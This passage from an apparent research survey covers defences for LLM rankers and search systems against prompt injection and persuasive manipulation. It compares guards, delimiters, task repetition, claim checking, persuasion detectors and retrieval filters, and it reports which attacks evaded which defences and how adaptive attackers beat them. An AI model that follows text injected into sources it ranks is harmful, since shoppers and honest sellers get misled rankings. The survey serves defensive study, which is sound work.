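Li and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to treat late text as an attack, because attacks in the training data usually come late. They also report a large average loss of accuracy on unfamiliar topics, but those averages come mostly from the same two-question prompts, so they largely reflect the position effect. The loss on the first question, 8 points for StruQ and 13 for SecAlign, is a fairer measure of how much the defences reduce accuracy in general.

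A model trained to follow one instruction and treat the rest as data may be right to skip a second question. A ranker might never refuse passages this way, because they are not questions. But the training could make the model discount late text in general, which would hurt passages near the end of a list. An operator could check this by moving a relevant passage through every position. A model that discounts injected text can also discount an innocent product, as may have happened with the Edifier earbuds.

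### Marking page text and repeating the task

An operator who cannot retrain the model can change the prompt. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) compared several such changes on question answering, where the retrieved text contained an instruction to do something else. With no defence, Llama-3.1-70B followed 70% of the injections in short contexts. Marking the retrieved text with delimiters lowered this to 57%, and repeating the task after the text lowered it to 29%.

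Success rates for individual attacks varied widely around the averages. When the injected text led gradually from the topic to the instruction, it still succeeded 97% of the time against marking and 80% against repetition. Warnings were also less effective in long documents. With a reminder not to follow instructions in the data, attacks succeeded 43% of the time in short contexts and 81% in contexts of about 4,000 words.

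These changes add only a few words and require no extra model call. But repeating the task can disturb the output format. In a test on agents, it cut the share of usable outputs from 99% to 78%, which would be a serious problem for a listwise ranker.

The RankGPT prompt already repeats the query and the ranking request after the last passage. Criteria hijacking still often worked against that prompt in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, so repeating the instructions may weaken the attack but does not stop it.

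### Detecting injected text

A guard is a classifier that flags suspicious passages. *Can It Reach the Generator?* tested three off-the-shelf guards on the seven attacks from its product-search pipeline. The researchers then fine-tuned the smallest, Prompt Guard 2, on attacked and clean product descriptions from 104 queries. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged passages that contain an attack and recall R is the share of attacks flagged. The last column covers lists in which about one document in ten carried an attack, and the others cover equal numbers of attacked and clean documents.

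| Added text | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Fine-tuned guard | Fine-tuned, one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria hijacking | 21.0 | 1.5 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 79.2 |
| Written argument | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 85.2 |
| Written review | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 98.1 | 84.4 |
| Text revised by a second model | 19.7 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 95.4 | 78.9 |
| StealthRank | 25.7 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 98.4 | 82.6 |
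| RAF | 21.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90.4 | 76.2 |
| Gradient string | 73.8 | 1.5 | 80.6 | 98.6 | 82.1 |

The written arguments and reviews, which were the most effective attacks in the full pipeline, got past all three off-the-shelf guards. Prompt Guard 2 detected criteria hijacking, which looks like a typical injection, and raised no false alarms.

The fine-tuned guard averaged 96.9% on balanced data and 81.2% when one in ten descriptions was an attack. It detected attacks of every type but missed some individual attacks, although the researchers write that it "detects every attack". Judging from its scores on RAF, it missed about 15% of the descriptions edited with that method.

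The training and test data contained the same attack types, and only the queries were new. Criteria hijacking adds the same text to every document, so it is easy to recognise again. The results do not show how the guard would handle an attack type it had not been trained on.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

The lower score at one in ten comes mainly from false alarms. If a share b of passages carry an attack, and the guard catches a share r of them while flagging a share f of clean passages, then

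share of alarms that are false = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + rb].

Suppose the guard catches every attack and flags 3% of clean passages. Among 1,000 passages with 100 attacks, it raises 100 correct alarms and 27 false ones, so 21% of its alarms are false. If only one of the 1,000 passages is an attack, it raises one correct alarm and about 30 false ones, so 97% are false.

When one document in ten was an attack, 29% of the documents the guard flagged were clean. The researchers attribute this to the imbalance between clean and attacked documents, but that explains only part of it. At the balanced test's rate, with about 3% of clean documents flagged, the share would have been 21%. The reported figures imply that the guard flagged a little over 4% of clean documents in the unbalanced test.

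Attacks may be much rarer on the open web. In the crawl described earlier, about eight pages in a million contained injections. At that frequency, a detector with a 3% false-alarm rate would raise about 3,750 false alarms for each correct one. Commercial searches probably return more injected pages than a general crawl, but an operator should still estimate how common injections are in its own results before removing pages automatically.

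Guards also raise more false alarms on harmless text that contains words common in attacks. Li and colleagues tested guards on 113 harmless prompts containing such words. LakeraGuard flagged 58.5% of them, ProtectAIv2 53.9% and Prompt Guard 2 11.5%. Removing the words lowered the rates to 47.7%, 23.8% and 1.7%, so the words explained most of the false alarms for Prompt Guard 2 but few for LakeraGuard. In a search engine, these errors would affect pages about computer administration or prompt injection.

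Removing only the injected part of a page, rather than rejecting the whole page, can still destroy useful text. Phan and colleagues tested a trained filter that reduced attack success to zero on short contexts, but with the filter in place, Llama-3.1-70B answered only 4% of questions correctly under the gradual attack. Vo and colleagues found that PromptArmor, which removed most directives before a model graded the passage, sometimes deleted or changed legitimate text in passages with no clear injection.

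### Why claims are harder to filter

Product descriptions don't normally contain text addressed to a language model, so finding such text is evidence of manipulation. False claims are harder to detect because they look like the ordinary content of a description. A filter has to check them against other facts or rely on an indirect sign such as persuasive style.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, tested prompt-based defences on models that rank products using web pages. For 600 shopping requests, they rewrote one seller's page at a time to promote a product that did not suit the user well. Some versions left out a limitation or claimed a feature the product lacked, and others contained text aimed at the model. The table shows how often the unsuitable product reached the top three, in per cent.

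| Condition | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful page | 3.4 | 8.1 | 12.7 |
| Manipulated page, no defence | 79.6 | 78.3 | 90.9 |
| Told to ignore instructions in sources | 77.4 | 81.3 | 90.5 |
| Told to require clear support for claims | 64.5 | 67.3 | 88.2 |
| Checks claims against evidence before ranking | 49.9 | 39.1 | 73.2 |

Ignoring instructions made almost no difference because most of the manipulation did not depend on them. The evidence check worked best. It made the model write down what supported and what contradicted each important claim before ranking. On Qwen3.6-27B it also raised ranking quality, measured by a version of nDCG based on suitability for the user, from 63.6 to 77.4 out of 100. On Devstral the score fell slightly, from 59.2 to 56.3.

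The check has to come before the ranking. When Wen and colleagues instead asked for a reason and citations with each recommendation, Gemma's score fell from 68.6 to 39.9. The check also takes longer, because the model writes more, and it needs other sources. All the other pages in this experiment were truthful, but an attacker may fake agreement between sources. One attack in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) uses three different kinds of source that all recommend the same thing.

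*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looks for persuasion instead of checking facts. A language model scores each candidate on five persuasive devices, such as disparaging named rivals or telling a story that leads to a verdict. The system moves flagged candidates to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason, so a seller can appeal.

A test of the detector used GPT-4o-mini as the ranker and 1,152 texts made by Jin and colleagues' methods. The detector caught 90% of the written arguments and 96% of the reviews, and flagged 1.2% of honest texts. On web passages, it caught only 50% of the arguments and 77% of the reviews.

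These attacks were unusually easy to spot because they were about 3.6 times as long as honest texts. A simple length limit caught 87% of the arguments and 80% of the reviews. The same model wrote the attacks, ranked the candidates and judged the persuasion, though results were similar with GPT-4o as the judge. The detector flagged only 2% of pages with added query words and 3% of those with added statistics, because it detects argument and these pages contain almost none.

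A system that rewrites or shortens every candidate doesn't need to identify the manipulated one. On a smaller set with 105 successful attacks, paraphrasing blocked 98, while truncation and the detector each blocked 104. But paraphrasing pushed 4.0% of honest products out of the top three and truncation 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for the detector. Truncation is the only one of the three that doesn't need an extra model call for each candidate.

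### Limiting which pages and sentences reach the model

First-stage retrieval already drops some injected pages by accident. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, do it deliberately. Their system examines the first 100 results for a query and gives each page a risk score

s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir).

Here r is the page's relevance score, a measures signs of search spam, i measures how much the text resembles an instruction, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The products ar and ir let a and i count differently on highly relevant pages. The system skips pages where this number is above a threshold and fills the top ten from the remaining results.

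The researchers built pages that were designed to rank well for scientific claims and contained an unrelated instruction. With BM25, the defence cut the share of these pages in the top ten from 94% to 16%. Ranking quality on clean data hardly changed (nDCG@10 fell by 0.0018), and the system wrongly skipped about 0.6% of clean results. Using the spam signs alone gave similar protection but lowered nDCG@10 by 0.11, averaged over three retrievers.

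The test pages used new instructions, but all four ways of building the pages had already been used during development. The study also does not show that the filter prevents successful attacks, because in a follow-up with 104 injected pages, neither of two small models clearly carried out an injected task even without the filter. The injected tasks did not concern ranking, and a page that promotes a product through claims alone would contain no instructions for the filter to detect.

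Phan and colleagues filter individual sentences or short groups of them. Their method, MINE, converts each one and the query into vectors, then searches for weights that maximise

−½ log(1 − c²) − 0.4V.

The first term rises with c, the similarity between the query and the weighted average of the selected pieces. It is 0.09 at c = 0.4 and 0.51 at c = 0.8. V measures how far the selected pieces lie from their average, so the second term penalises pieces that do not fit with the rest. The model receives only the pieces with the highest weights.

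With this filter, ordinary injections in short contexts succeeded at most 1.2% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on clean text barely changed, at 92.2% with the filter and 92.5% without it. The second term matters, because choosing pieces by their similarity to the query alone let 7.6% of attacks succeed on the same model.

The method suits injections that change the subject, such as a request for an advertisement in the middle of a history page. It should do much worse against ranking attacks, because their text is usually about the query. Phan and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that text planted to change an answer is on topic by design. They tested question answering and agents but not rankers.

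### Changing the ranking procedure

Scoring passages one at a time is the simplest change, but how well it protects against injected instructions is still unknown. Swapping the order of a pair removes a preference for one position, but it doesn't stop an injected instruction, which moves with the passage. In *Ranked by Position*, training a listwise model to give the same ranking for different input orders nearly eliminated attacks that reordered the candidates, but this training doesn't protect against added text either.

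Repeating a comparison and taking the majority helps against attacks that usually fail, but makes attacks that usually succeed even more likely to succeed. If an injected passage wins each independent run with probability p, it wins the majority of three with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This lowers a 40% chance to 35%, but raises a 60% chance to 65% and a 95% chance to 99%. Real runs on the same text are not independent, so the change would be smaller, and three runs take three times as much compute as one.

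An operator could also choose a model such as Flan-T5, which resisted the injections in Yin and colleagues' tests but is vulnerable to other kinds of text.

Signals that the page's author does not write are more promising. *Can It Reach the Generator?* mentions ratings, brand reputation and past sales, but did not test them. The system could calculate

total = (1 − w) × text score + w × trusted score.

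Suppose an honest product has a text score of 0.70 and a trusted score of 0.80, while an injection has raised a rival's text score to 0.95 but left its trusted score at 0.30. In a weighted average of the two scores, the honest product wins if the trusted score's weight, w, is more than one third. It is safer for the operator to combine the scores in code, because if the ratings are only part of the prompt, an attacker can inject invented ratings or an instruction to ignore the real ones.

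Relying on signals such as sales history puts new sellers at a disadvantage, along with unusual products that suit a particular query better than the popular ones. Many web pages have no comparable signal. Sellers can also manipulate these signals. *Paying to Know* (2026), a position paper on shopping agents, lists fake reviews and reputation gaming among the risks.

Code can also use trusted product data to enforce firm requirements. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, Gemma's first recommendation broke one of the user's requirements in 76% of manipulated trials, compared with 17% when the page was truthful. If the requirement is a maximum price, code can check the trusted price and exclude a product that exceeds the limit, whatever its page claims.

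Checks in code are attractive because injected text cannot override their rules. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. All those that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while an output filter allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Ranking has no equally simple check, because a manipulated order looks like any other valid order.

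### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks shows how well it handles attackers who do not know about it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

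Defences can still make attacks harder. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a filter that cleaned outside text before an agent read it. Only an attacker who adapted to the filter over ten rounds had noticeable success, and even that was limited. Ten rounds is a small number, however. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), which found Gemini 4 Argon to be the most robust model, 13% of attacks on it succeeded when the attacker had 150 queries, and 34% succeeded with the full query budget.

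The defences covered here have had very different tests.

| Defence | What the researchers tested it on | Attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ and SecAlign, in Li and colleagues | Harmless questions and prompts | None |
| Repeating the task | Question answering and agents | Tested with an attack aimed at MINE |
| Fine-tuned guard | Attacked documents from a product-ranking pipeline | None |
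| PromptArmor, in Vo and colleagues | Models that grade passages singly | Yes, and some adapted text got through |
| Checking claims before ranking | Product recommenders | None |
| Persuasion detector | A ranker of products and web passages | Weakened attacks only |
| Skipping risky search results | Search results | None |
| MINE | Question answering and agents | Yes, on question answering |

The attack was designed to defeat MINE and not the other defences, which put MINE at a disadvantage in the comparison. The attacker knew the method and all its settings. Attack success on Llama-3.1-70B rose to 4.8% in short contexts and 23.2% in long ones, and accuracy in long contexts fell to 65%. In short contexts, repeating the task kept accuracy at 80% with an attack success rate of 16%, so Phan and colleagues' claim that MINE is the only usable defence under this attack is too strong for short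 contexts.

Yu and colleagues gave the persuasion detector a milder test by shortening the attacks until they were no longer than honest descriptions. At its strict threshold, the detector stopped few of the shortened attacks, but these reached the top three in only 17.5% to 19% of cases, compared with 51% for the full-length versions.

Anyone can run a search and see where a page appears, which helps attackers test ways of manipulating a ranker. Limiting repeated queries would slow them down, but they could still practise on a similar open model first.
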